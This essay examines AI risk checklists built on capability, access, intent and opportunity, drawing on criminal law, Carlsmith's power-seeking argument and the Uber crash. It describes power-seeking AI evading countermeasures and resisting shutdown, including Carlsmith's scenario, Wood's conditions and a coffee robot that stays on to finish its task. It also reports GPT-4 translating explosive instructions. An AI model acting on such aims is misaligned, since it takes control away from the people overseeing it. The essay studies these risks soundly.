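# Harm that nobody intends: what AI risk checklists built on capability, access, intent and opportunity leave out

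## What a precondition checklist claims

People who manage the risks of artificial intelligence (developers, regulators, the operators of hospitals and power grids) often want a short list of what must be in place before serious harm can happen. One such list has four entries. Some actor must be capable of causing the harm, have access to whatever it requires, intend it, and find an opportunity to carry it out. A "precondition checklist" is any list of this kind, whose author holds that each condition is necessary for harm and that blocking any one of them therefore prevents it.

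There is no standard four-part list. Detectives use three conditions, defence analysts use two, and writers on AI catastrophe have proposed sets of three and of five, with different members. The list of capability, access, intent and opportunity combines these, and is useful because it shows the common elements together.

### The four conditions and their logic

Harm means death, injury or serious loss to people, their property or the institutions they depend on, whatever the cause. If the term covered only deliberate harm, intent would be necessary by definition, and there would be no question of whether harm can occur without it.

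Capability is what an actor or an AI system can do when it tries. Access is the actor's ability to reach the model, tools, data or physical systems that the harm requires. An engineer may know exactly how to open a dam's floodgates but be unable to get into the control room. Intent is aiming at the harm, either as a goal or as a means to one, though some looser readings of the word require much less. Opportunity is circumstances in which the actor can carry out the act and nobody stops it.

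A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary house fire and nowhere near sufficient. The author of a precondition checklist makes a claim of the first sort, four times over:

> If harm occurs, then capability, access, intent and opportunity were all present.

Turned round, the same claim becomes a recipe for prevention:

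> If even one of the four is absent, no harm occurs.

Only the second form is useful in practice. A safety team that can reliably remove one condition does not have to remove the other three, or even know whether they hold. For example, a utility that keeps its pump controls off every outside network does not need to find out which outsiders want to harm it, as long as nobody inside wants to.

This convenience depends on a strong claim, that harm never occurs when any one of the four conditions is missing. A single harm that occurred without one of them refutes the claim for that condition, however many other cases fit the list. The claim does not require the four conditions together to guarantee harm, since an attacker who meets all of them may still give up.

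### Detectives and Cold War analysts

Part of the list comes from police work. Rossmo (2021), in *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, describes motive, means and opportunity as the three classic requirements of a crime and matches them to an investigator's questions: motive to why, means to what and how, and opportunity to where and when. Together they help answer who. Detectives use them after collecting evidence, generating suspects (sometimes thousands in a serious case) and ranking them. A suspect who was in another city that night had no opportunity and is ruled out. A suspect who remains may still be innocent, since according to Rossmo only a witness, a confession or physical evidence can prove guilt.

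Detectives assessing suspects are generally already treating the event as a crime, so they can safely assume that someone had a reason to commit it. Someone asking how an AI system might come to cause harm has no offence yet and can't safely make the same assumption. The detective's list also uses motive where the four-part list uses intent. Motive is a person's reason for acting, whereas intent is what the person aims to do, and criminal courts generally don't require proof of motive to convict.

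The other ancestor is threat assessment. Defence analysts have long written threat as capability multiplied by intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to what appears to be its source, a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer on threat perception and the arms race, where it runs:

> threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because perceived threat is capability multiplied by intent, it falls to zero if either one does. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody, but that never happened. According to Greenhough, the fall of the Soviet Union brought intent to zero instead.

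Under Singer's formula, an armed missile that nobody intends to fire adds nothing to the threat, however poor its wiring. That is reasonable for measuring how threatened one state feels by another, which was Singer's aim, but it would be a bad result for an engineer responsible for preventing accidents at the silo.

The two traditions together supply most of the four-part list. The detective's "means" is close to the analyst's "capability", and both traditions consider the actor's purposes. Opportunity comes only from the detective, since Singer's formula has no term for it. Access is a separate entry because a developer can keep a very capable model on its own servers and decide who can use it, and how much of it.

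### A misuse case with numbers

Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause, and a precondition checklist handles it well. For example, a checklist can help estimate the chance that one former contractor of a town's water company will use an AI coding model to shut down the town's pumps within a year. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Say there is a 0.5 chance that the model, in this person's hands, can produce working intrusion software. Given that it can, there is a 0.2 chance that the person can reach both a version of the model that will help and the network that controls the pumps. Given capability and access, the chance that the person aims to shut the pumps down is 0.1. Given all three, the chance that circumstances let the attack go through before anyone stops it is 0.3. Each number after the first is a conditional probability, that is,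 the chance of one condition in those cases where the earlier ones already hold. Numbers of this kind may be multiplied without any assumption that the conditions are independent of one another:

> P(all four) = P(capability) × P(access, given capability) × P(intent, given both) × P(opportunity, given all three)
>
> = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

So the chance is three in a thousand. Now suppose the people defending the waterworks can halve one factor.

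| Factor halved | Calculation | Result | A safeguard that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.0015 | The developer filters material on attacking industrial controls out of the training data |
| Access | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.0015 | The developer checks identities before unlocking advanced cyber functions; the utility revokes old passwords |
| Intent | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.0015 | Police trace and prosecute such attacks, which deters some people |
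| Opportunity | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.15 | 0.0015 | The utility watches its network around the clock and can switch the pumps to manual |

Every row gives the same figure, because halving a large factor lowers the risk as much as halving a small one. The defenders should therefore look for the easiest halving, regardless of which factor looks most alarming. Subtracting the same amount from different factors has unequal effects: taking 0.1 off capability lowers the product to 0.0024, while taking 0.1 off intent lowers it to zero. If the defenders halve all four factors, the risk falls to a sixteenth, about 0.0002. Different people are responsible for the four rows, so the list is also useful because a developer, a utility and a police force can each see from it what they can contribute.

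A safeguard may change more than one factor. Suppose the identity check turns away half of the people who had access, and everyone it turns away is harmless. Access drops from 0.2 to 0.1, but the share of would-be attackers among those who still have access doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The product stays at 0.003, so the check has not reduced the risk, although the access row in the table would show the risk cut in half.

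The other caution is that small risks add up across many people. If a thousand such people act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is about 95%. Halving each person's chance of success lowers that only to about 78%.

Neither caution changes the logic of the list. All four conditions are necessary for this harm to happen in this way. For example, without intent, the contractor would not attack the pumps.

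### Lists for catastrophe

Writers on catastrophic risk have used the same form with the AI system itself in the offender's place. The best-known version is probably the one that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its subject is one particular danger, that AI systems pursuing ends their developers did not intend (a failure known as misalignment) will gain power over people and keep it. Carlsmith concentrates on systems with three properties:

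- advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy;
- agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world;
- strategic awareness, which means that this model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or losing power over humans and the real world.

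A system can plan without having strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a planner, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. The combination is dangerous because power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans and understands what power would do for it has a reason to seek power.

One of the three properties, planning in pursuit of objectives, plays much the same role as intent, though the word "intent" does not appear among them. Carlsmith comes closer still to the four-part list when he says that whether a deployed system will in practice seek power in unintended ways depends on its capabilities, its objectives and its circumstances, which include physical constraints and monitoring. These three factors are similar to capability, intent and opportunity.

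He also gives a good reason for starting from an agent with aims. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. Similarly, an AI system that does not seek power can do a great deal of damage, but the power it already has limits that damage, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. It is hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future. This argument justifies putting something like intent on the list for harms on that scale. It is much weaker for smaller harms, because a fault can kill many people before anyone notices and corrects it.

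Other papers list different preconditions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and adds situational awareness, meaning that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (Wood, 2023) proposes five conditions: the software can influence the real world; it has direct or indirect access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm humans; it operates in ways people might fail to understand or anticipate; it can foresee human countermeasures and act against them; and it can move quickly or stealthily enough to do catastrophic damage before anyone switches it off. These conditions include access and something like opportunity, but not intent.

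Wood wrote his list because a style of argument irritated him. A sceptic claims that worry about AI depends on some precondition, such as Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) holding for three more decades, then shows that the precondition is doubtful and dismisses the worry. This reasoning is valid if the precondition is necessary, but the sceptic has usually not checked whether it is. In the comments under Wood's post, a reader named Nikos Helios pointed out that the fourth condition on Wood's own list might not be essential. A system that launched fifty harmful plans at once would not have to foresee any countermeasure, because people might be unable to fight off even one or two of them in time. If this is possible, the fourth condition is not necessary, and a safeguard that removes it prevents less than Wood's list implies.

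Carlsmith breaks his argument into six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and gives each a rough probability of happening by 2070. The first is that it becomes feasible to build systems with the three properties (65%), and the second is that there are strong incentives to do so (80%). The third is that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%). The fourth is that some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%). The fifth is that this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%), and the sixth is that the loss is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, an estimate that Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He warns that long chains of this kind can mislead, because people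 hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so every added step tends to lower the total. Lengthening a checklist from four conditions to seven carries the same risk of making harm look too unlikely.

Carlsmith calls the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound, because a catastrophe of the kind he describes could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway, or someone might build a system with all three out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes scenarios in which the wrong people gain power through AI.

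A precondition checklist treats each condition as necessary for harm, so the probability that all of them hold is an upper bound on the risk. If the conditions are instead jointly sufficient, as Carlsmith's six premises are, that probability is a lower bound. It equals the risk only if the conditions are both necessary and jointly sufficient. A reader who takes Carlsmith's premises for a checklist, refutes one and concludes that the danger is over has mistaken a lower bound for an upper bound. Carlsmith says only that he would feel a lot less worried if one of the premises turned out to be false.

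The waterworks can show what hangs on this. The full chance that the pumps stop is a sum:

> P(pumps stop) = P(pumps stop with all four conditions present) + P(pumps stop with at least one condition missing)

For the single contractor, the first term is at most 0.003. The four numbers don't measure the second term. Suppose the utility also runs an AI maintenance system that has a 0.002 chance of misreading a sensor and shutting down the pumps within the year. If deterrence reduced the contractor's intent to zero, the product would also be zero, but the town would still face a 0.002 chance of losing its water. Software in general can cause harm through bugs, misconfiguration, gaps in its specification or hacking, as Wood observes, and only the hacking requires anyone to intend harm.

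A list titled "conditions for harm from AI" implies that AI causes no harm unless every condition is met. Anyone relying on a list with that sort of title, whatever its entries, needs to know whether every route to the harm passes through all of the conditions. A list titled "conditions for a deliberate attack" can fairly leave unintended harm for others to cover.

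## Deciding what counts as intent, and whose

The contractor who wants to shut down a town's pumps plainly intends harm. Intent is less clear in the many cases where people cause harm they don't want but expect, or would have expected after a minute's thought. Whether a precondition checklist covers such harm depends on how its author interprets "intent" and whether the intent has to belong to a person or could belong to an AI system.

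### From purpose to accident

Criminal lawyers have carefully classified states of mind because prison sentences depend on the distinctions. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted and many US states have adapted, defines four kinds of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A pure accident involves none of these, and nobody is at fault.

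One example can illustrate all five. The manager of the town's water company installs an AI controller that sets the pressure in the pipes. One night the controller lowers the pressure, a dialysis clinic on a hill runs out of water, and a patient dies. The controller does the same thing in every version, and only the manager's conduct and state of mind differ.

If the manager has a grudge against the clinic's owner and wants to ruin him, cutting off the water is what the Code calls his "conscious object", and he acts purposely. He also acts purposely if he bears no grudge but wants the clinic to close so that he can buy its land, because harm chosen as a means also counts. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case of 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. The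 result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

If the manager only wants a smaller electricity bill, but an engineer has told him that the clinic is practically certain to lose its water, he acts knowingly under the Code. English lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton's example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. English courts have accepted oblique intent as sufficient for murder in some cases, whereas the Model Penal Code defines "with intent" as purpose alone. The word "intent" on a checklist, without a definition, could have either meaning.

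If the engineer instead puts the chance of the clinic running dry at half a percent a night, and the manager goes ahead without warning anyone, he is probably reckless. Under the Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would act. The severity of the outcome matters, since, as Ashton points out, a 0.5% chance of killing someone is hardly comparable to a 0.5% chance of breaking a window. Repetition matters too, because if the nights are independent, half a percent a night becomes 84% over a year and 99.6% over three years. A manager who is only reckless about tonight is therefore close to certain of harm if he plans to leave the controller running for three years. Operators of AI systems often run the same model thousands of times, so recklessness about one run can easily amount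 to knowledge about all of them together.

A negligent manager doesn't know about the risk but should. Perhaps he never reads the engineer's report, or never asks whether anyone on the hill needs water at night.

Finally, the harm may be a pure accident, in which the manager did everything anyone could reasonably ask. He tests the controller for months and consults the clinic, but the water fails anyway because of an unmapped valve that a plumber fitted forty years ago. With AI, negligence and accident are hard to tell apart, because developers can often say truthfully that they did not foresee exactly how a system would fail. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on how US negligence law should treat autonomous AI agents, argues that this excuse misallocates responsibility when it rests on the causal path being novel or obscure. On that view, a manager who skipped the tests could not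 defend himself by showing that the controller failed in a way nobody had seen before.

Under the Code, a more culpable state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so acting purposely also satisfies a requirement of recklessness. Whoever writes a checklist therefore has to choose a minimum. If intent means purpose, four of the five versions are harms without intent, and any one of them refutes the claim that intent is necessary. If negligence is enough to count as intent, only the version with the unmapped valve refutes that claim.

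### Known risks and the word "accident"

People who worry about catastrophe from AI often sort it into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger (2023) argues that the most likely catastrophes are neither. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, which he regards as the default for any unregulated technology that can do great harm to outsiders. He thinks the word "accident" excuses the companies by suggesting that nobody could have predicted the result, while "misuse" suggests that someone set out to do harm. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for a large personal benefit.

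In the comments, Steven Byrnes proposed keeping a distinction between catastrophes that the people who switched on the AI wanted and those they didn't. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" carries plenty of blame when applied to a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought that "structural" sounded like an excuse instead, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. "Structural" is Krueger's own term for risks that come from the incentives and environment actors face. Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point, but still thought that "structural" often describes reality better. He worried that people would otherwise conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives pushing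 them towards less caution.

Shah seems to be right that "accident" doesn't imply innocence, at least in engineering. Byrnes gave another example, President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had "accident" in its title and assigned a great deal of blame. But Krueger's gap remains even if "accident" means only that a system behaved, or people operated it, in a way nobody wanted. The manager who knows that the clinic will lose its water commits no misuse, since he doesn't aim at the harm. It is hard to call the death an accident either, because the controller is running just as he wants it to. A checklist that defines intent as purpose also leaves him out, although he could have saved the patient by leaving the pressure alone.

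Real cases are also hard to classify because outsiders rarely know what people had in mind. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* discusses a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overcautious compared with its competitors. The post described this as partly an accident, involving some incompetence. A commenter found it hard to believe that the engineers hadn't realised the car would be less safe, and thought they had put looking good ahead of safety. The reply accepted that "accident" was at most part of the description, and that malice, incompetence and incentives are often mixed.

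Calling the risk "recklessness risk" would name it after a state of mind. Rob Bensinger, commenting under Krueger's post, predicted that a machine-learning researcher would see nothing reckless in their own daily work and conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He also thought the label would draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI itself. A checklist entry for human intent carries the same danger.

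### Whether an AI system can intend anything

If the intent on a checklist may belong to the AI system, its author needs some way of telling when a system has any. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that makes no reference to consciousness. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for acting as it does. To find out, imagine that some other action would also bring the outcome about. If the other action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. In symbols, an agent that takes action *a* intends outcome *o* if there is an alternative action *a′* for which

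> U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

where U is expected utility, a measure of how well the agent expects to do by its own goals. A further condition keeps out whatever is superfluous. If part of a set of outcomes passes the test without the rest, the agent did not intend the rest.

Suppose, for example, that the pump controller scores 10 points for each night the electricity bill falls and 0 for any other night, and that what happens to the clinic doesn't affect its score. It can lower the pressure, which cuts the bill and leaves the clinic without water, or keep the pressure as it is, which does neither.

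| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Score for lowering the pressure | Score for leaving it alone | Does the controller intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | (no outcome to test) |
| The bill falls | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| The clinic runs dry | 10 | 0 | No |

Now suppose the bill falls only because the clinic, a very large customer, stops drawing water. If the clinic were going to run dry anyway, the bill would fall even if the controller left the pressure alone, so leaving it alone would also score 10. The controller therefore intends the clinic to run dry, as a means to a smaller bill. The same reasoning applies to a robot that Ward and colleagues describe, which resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. The robot intends to stay on, though its final goal is only the coffee.

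This narrow reading of intent includes means but excludes side effects, even ones the agent foresees with certainty. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows the fire will destroy Alice's car, then on this reading he does not intend to destroy the car. But Ashton expects algorithms to do criminal harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they may pursue one outcome single-mindedly and without common sense. If he is right, a checklist that uses Ward and colleagues' definition will miss most of the serious harm AI systems do on their own.

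The definition can also be used to test systems whose goals nobody knows. Researchers fix the outcome in advance and see whether the behaviour changes. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they placed a coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Ward and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already mentioned a banana, but not when the message mentioned an apple.

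In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. On a naive reading, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it acted differently once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the outcome was unintended. Alternatively, it may have recognised them all along, and the mention of C-4 made harmlessness outweigh helpfulness, in which case the outcome may have been intended. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

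The behavioural test is most reliable for a system that adapts to every change as a perfectly rational agent would. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models fit that description. Taken literally, the test also implies that even a thermostat intends to keep a room warm.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take the opposite approach. The two Yale law professors hold that present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so they fear that laws requiring intent would let people escape liability by using a program. For example, if someone asks a language model for a person's criminal record and the model invents a list of crimes, a defamation court cannot sensibly ask whether the model acted with malice. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product, and would require its designers to take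 reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings. American courts ask what a human speaker actually had in mind partly because a stricter rule would frighten people out of legitimate speech, but a program does not need that protection because it cannot be frightened.

Where a law requires intent, Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This may be a sensible way to decide who pays for a harm, but it would be useless on a risk checklist, because every foreseeable harm would then count as intended, whatever safeguards were in place.

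*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts have never needed to find a mind before finding intent. They convict corporations, which have no minds, and infer people's intentions from their conduct. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, based on five factors: the system's autonomy, its persistence in pursuing a goal, whether its design encourages reliance, its opacity, and the setting in which people use it. To test persistence, they told an AI agent to build a working server with a login system, then obstructed it with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up.

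That is reasonable evidence that such systems persist at one kind of software task, but the task was harmless, so it isn't evidence that they aim at harm. Two of the five factors, opacity and setting, have little to do with what a system aims at and are instead reasons to hold someone responsible for it. Like Ayres and Balkin, Gervais and Nay want to hold a person or a company responsible, since nobody can punish, deter or shame a machine. A court can decide who is responsible after the harm, but someone using a checklist to prevent harm needs to know beforehand whether a system aims at it.

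### When one actor has the capability and another the intent

Capability and intent need not belong to the same actor. At the waterworks, the AI model had the capability and the contractor had the intent. A highly capable system that lacked the planning and strategic awareness on Carlsmith's list could still cause a catastrophe if people supplied both. For example, an intelligence agency might direct such a system against another country's networks, choosing when to strike and hiding the operation from investigators. Stuxnet, a computer worm with no aims of its own, sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges because its makers intended it to.

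These cases refute the claim that an AI system must have aims before it can be used for catastrophic harm. They don't refute the four-part list, because somebody still intends the harm. They do show that its author could mean two different things:

On the single-actor reading, one actor has capability, access, intent and opportunity. On the shared reading, each condition is met by somebody or something involved, but not necessarily the same one for all four.

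The single-actor version can work if a tool's capability counts as its user's, but it still encourages people to assess one actor at a time, which can lead them to miss serious risks. The developer examines its model, finds capability but no aims, and marks intent as absent. The contractor's new employer knows he has a grudge but can't write intrusion software, and marks capability as absent. Each is right about the actor it assessed, but the contractor could still use the model to stop the pumps.

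Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who deliberately gets an unwitting person to carry out a crime is guilty of it. Ashton notes that the same applies to someone who uses an algorithm as a tool. The legal scholars Abbott and Sarch use the term "hard AI crime" for a case where an algorithm learns, without being told to, to do something that would be criminal if a person did it. Ashton explains that the owner can't be convicted as an accomplice in such a case, because that requires someone else to have committed a crime, and in law an algorithm can't commit one.

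Whether a hard AI crime is a counterexample to the checklist depends on what the algorithm was doing. If it aimed at the harm, then intent was present, in the machine. If the harm was a side effect and no person aimed at it either, the harm occurred without intent in the narrow sense, and the list has missed it. (Whether a company or a group of AI systems can intend something that none of its members intends is a further question.)

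### What each reading costs

A wider reading of intent covers more harms, but it also brings in more people.

| Least culpable state of mind that counts as intent | Versions of the clinic death that remain uncovered | People the analyst would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Known side effect, recklessness, negligence, accident | Those with something to gain from harming the clinic |
| Knowledge | Recklessness, negligence, accident | The same, plus anyone who knows that the clinic will lose its water |
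| Recklessness | Negligence, accident | The same, plus anyone knowingly running a serious risk |
| Negligence | Accident | Potentially everyone who supplies, approves or runs a controller |

If intent means purpose, the police can draw up a short list of suspects, and the threat of prison may deter some of them. If negligence is enough, the list includes most of the industry, and the threat works less well. A malicious manager can weigh his chances of getting caught, but a negligent one hasn't noticed the risk. Liability may make managers more careful in general, as Ayres and Balkin hope, but a manager who has missed a particular risk needs an inspection or a call from the clinic to alert him to it.

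The wide reading also makes the checklist's arithmetic less useful. Prosecuting saboteurs might halve the chance that someone wants to stop the pumps, but it would do little about managers who never read reports. If "intent" covers both, the analyst can no longer tell how to halve that factor.

Counting knowledge as intent seems to have few drawbacks, because it adds only people who know what they are about to cause, and they can be deterred in much the same way as saboteurs. Recklessness is harder to decide. Reckless people also know that they are running a risk, but there may be very many of them. Negligence probably belongs under a separate heading, with its own safeguards. None of these readings of "intent" covers the case of the unmapped valve. The word would have to mean only that harm occurred, and nobody could use that definition to prevent harm.

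## Sorting harms by accident, misuse and structure

The clinic example varied one manager's state of mind to produce harms without intent. To look for other gaps, someone writing a checklist can test the four conditions against each category in a classification of harms that doesn't assume intent. One useful classification divides AI risk into accident, misuse and structure.

### Beyond the last step

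Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding structure as a third category because they thought the usual division into misuse and accidents missed a great deal. They describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. Accidents happen when an AI system behaves in unintended ways, for example when a self-driving car misreads the road.

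They argue that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The proposed remedies then target that step with ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so there may be better places to intervene.

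Both categories also encourage people to look for one agent who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. For misuse, this is a malicious person who might lose the motive or the access. For an accident, it is an engineer who might have been more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

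A precondition checklist is open to the same criticism because it is an agent-centred decomposition, meaning that it starts from one actor and works out what that actor would need to cause harm. If the main cause is the slope, listing what each skier needs will not identify it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that AI can make people's environment and incentives more dangerous. They discuss nuclear deterrence, with the railways of 1914 as a precedent, and mention monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. Harm in any of these areas could occur without a malfunction or an obvious misuse. Incentives also affect how people handle AI, because competition can push them into taking risks. They quote the US defence official Bob Work, who thought his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. A government in that position may build the weapons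 even if it sincerely prefers caution.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe want this perspective to complement the other two, not replace them. Better engineering still prevents some accidents.

### The single-agent counterfactual

The single-agent counterfactual is the question whether a risk would fall much if one actor behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't lay it out as a procedure, but their argument suggests one:

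1. State the harm and the period of time in question.
2. List the people, organisations and AI systems that contribute to the risk.
3. Pick one of them and imagine a specific, feasible change in its behaviour. Let the others react as they probably would, which may include taking its place.
4. Estimate the risk again, then undo the change and repeat the exercise with the next actor.

If one of these changes greatly reduces the risk, that actor is a good place to start. If none does, the analyst should look at what the actors have in common, such as a market or a deadline.

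For example, suppose twenty skiers cross a slope in a day, each with an independent 10% chance of setting off an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche is about 88%, and if one skier stays at home, it is still about 86%. If wardens clear the loose snow at dawn, so that each skier's chance falls to 1%, it drops to about 18%.

This test does not show whether anybody intends harm. In the earlier example, each of a thousand former contractors might attack the waterworks, and there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. If the police stop one of them, the chance is still 95%. No single contractor makes much difference, yet every successful attack involves capability, access, intent and opportunity. A risk can therefore look structural on this test without being a counterexample to the checklist. A counterexample requires a harm that nobody intends, whether or not one person could have prevented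 it.

### The Uber crash under three headings

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how incentives can cause what looks like a simple accident. As they tell it, commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators learned that the car had detected Herzberg in time to brake. It didn't brake because engineers had disabled the emergency brake. The engineers were worried about how the car compared with its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

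The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report nine months after their essay. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a more complicated account, with details that belong under each of the three headings.

**Accident.** The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators occasionally encountered such people.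 The software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay understates how serious this perception fault was.

**Misuse.** Nobody used the car to kill Herzberg, but people had deliberately limited its braking in two ways. Uber's software held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because its designers worried about false alarms. They relied on the human operator to take over during that second. If it was then too late to avoid a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on and the sensors working perfectly. The car missed the pedestrian in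 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. A critic might call her conduct, or the engineers', an unethical use of AI, which is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording. Neither was misuse in the sense of deliberately using an AI system to cause harm.

**Structure.** The evidence about incentives comes mainly from Business Insider, whose reporter spoke to seven current and former employees of the unit. They said managers feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and wanted to give him a smooth demonstration ride. A planning document allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration later in the year. Two days after it circulated, several engineers announced by email that they were switching off the car's emergency manoeuvres.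 They gave safety as the reason, saying that sudden braking or swerving could itself cause a crash if the operator didn't take over and other drivers weren't paying attention. Insiders thought a wish to please the boss was at least part of the reason.

The timing suggests a link between the chief executive and the brakes, but that link is less certain than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay implies. There is better evidence that incentives affected safety in other ways. Uber later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". A few months before the crash, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it log more miles with the same staff.

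The answer to the single-agent counterfactual depends on how the analyst sets it up. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Leaving Volvo's system on would probably have helped too, and the technical conflict was evidently solvable, since Uber made the system available after the crash. Either change might have saved Herzberg, so the risk was not structural if the question is only about this crash.

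Replacing the operator with someone else, alone in the same car for the same hours, would probably have done little to reduce the risk that Uber's test cars would kill a pedestrian over another year. The NTSB described her long distraction as typical of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely when it usually works. One manager, Robbie Miller, did behave differently from the rest. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, reported that Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving trucks, had emailed top management a warning about frequent accidents. The warning didn't prevent the crash, but he sent it only days before, so its failure is weak evidence that warnings were useless.

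The answer changes again if Uber as a whole counts as one agent. The NTSB attributed the poor risk assessment and the poor supervision of operators to the company's inadequate safety culture, and a more careful company could have fixed both. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calls the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. Anyone using the counterfactual should therefore first write down how broadly they define the harm and whether an "actor" is a person or a company.

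### Category or perspective

The crash was an accident with structural causes, so the headings overlap. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone argue that we should expect this overlap, because structure is primarily a perspective an analyst can take on any risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also call it a perspective. Others, including Krueger, need it to be a kind of risk. Krueger wanted a name for catastrophes that are neither accidents nor misuse.

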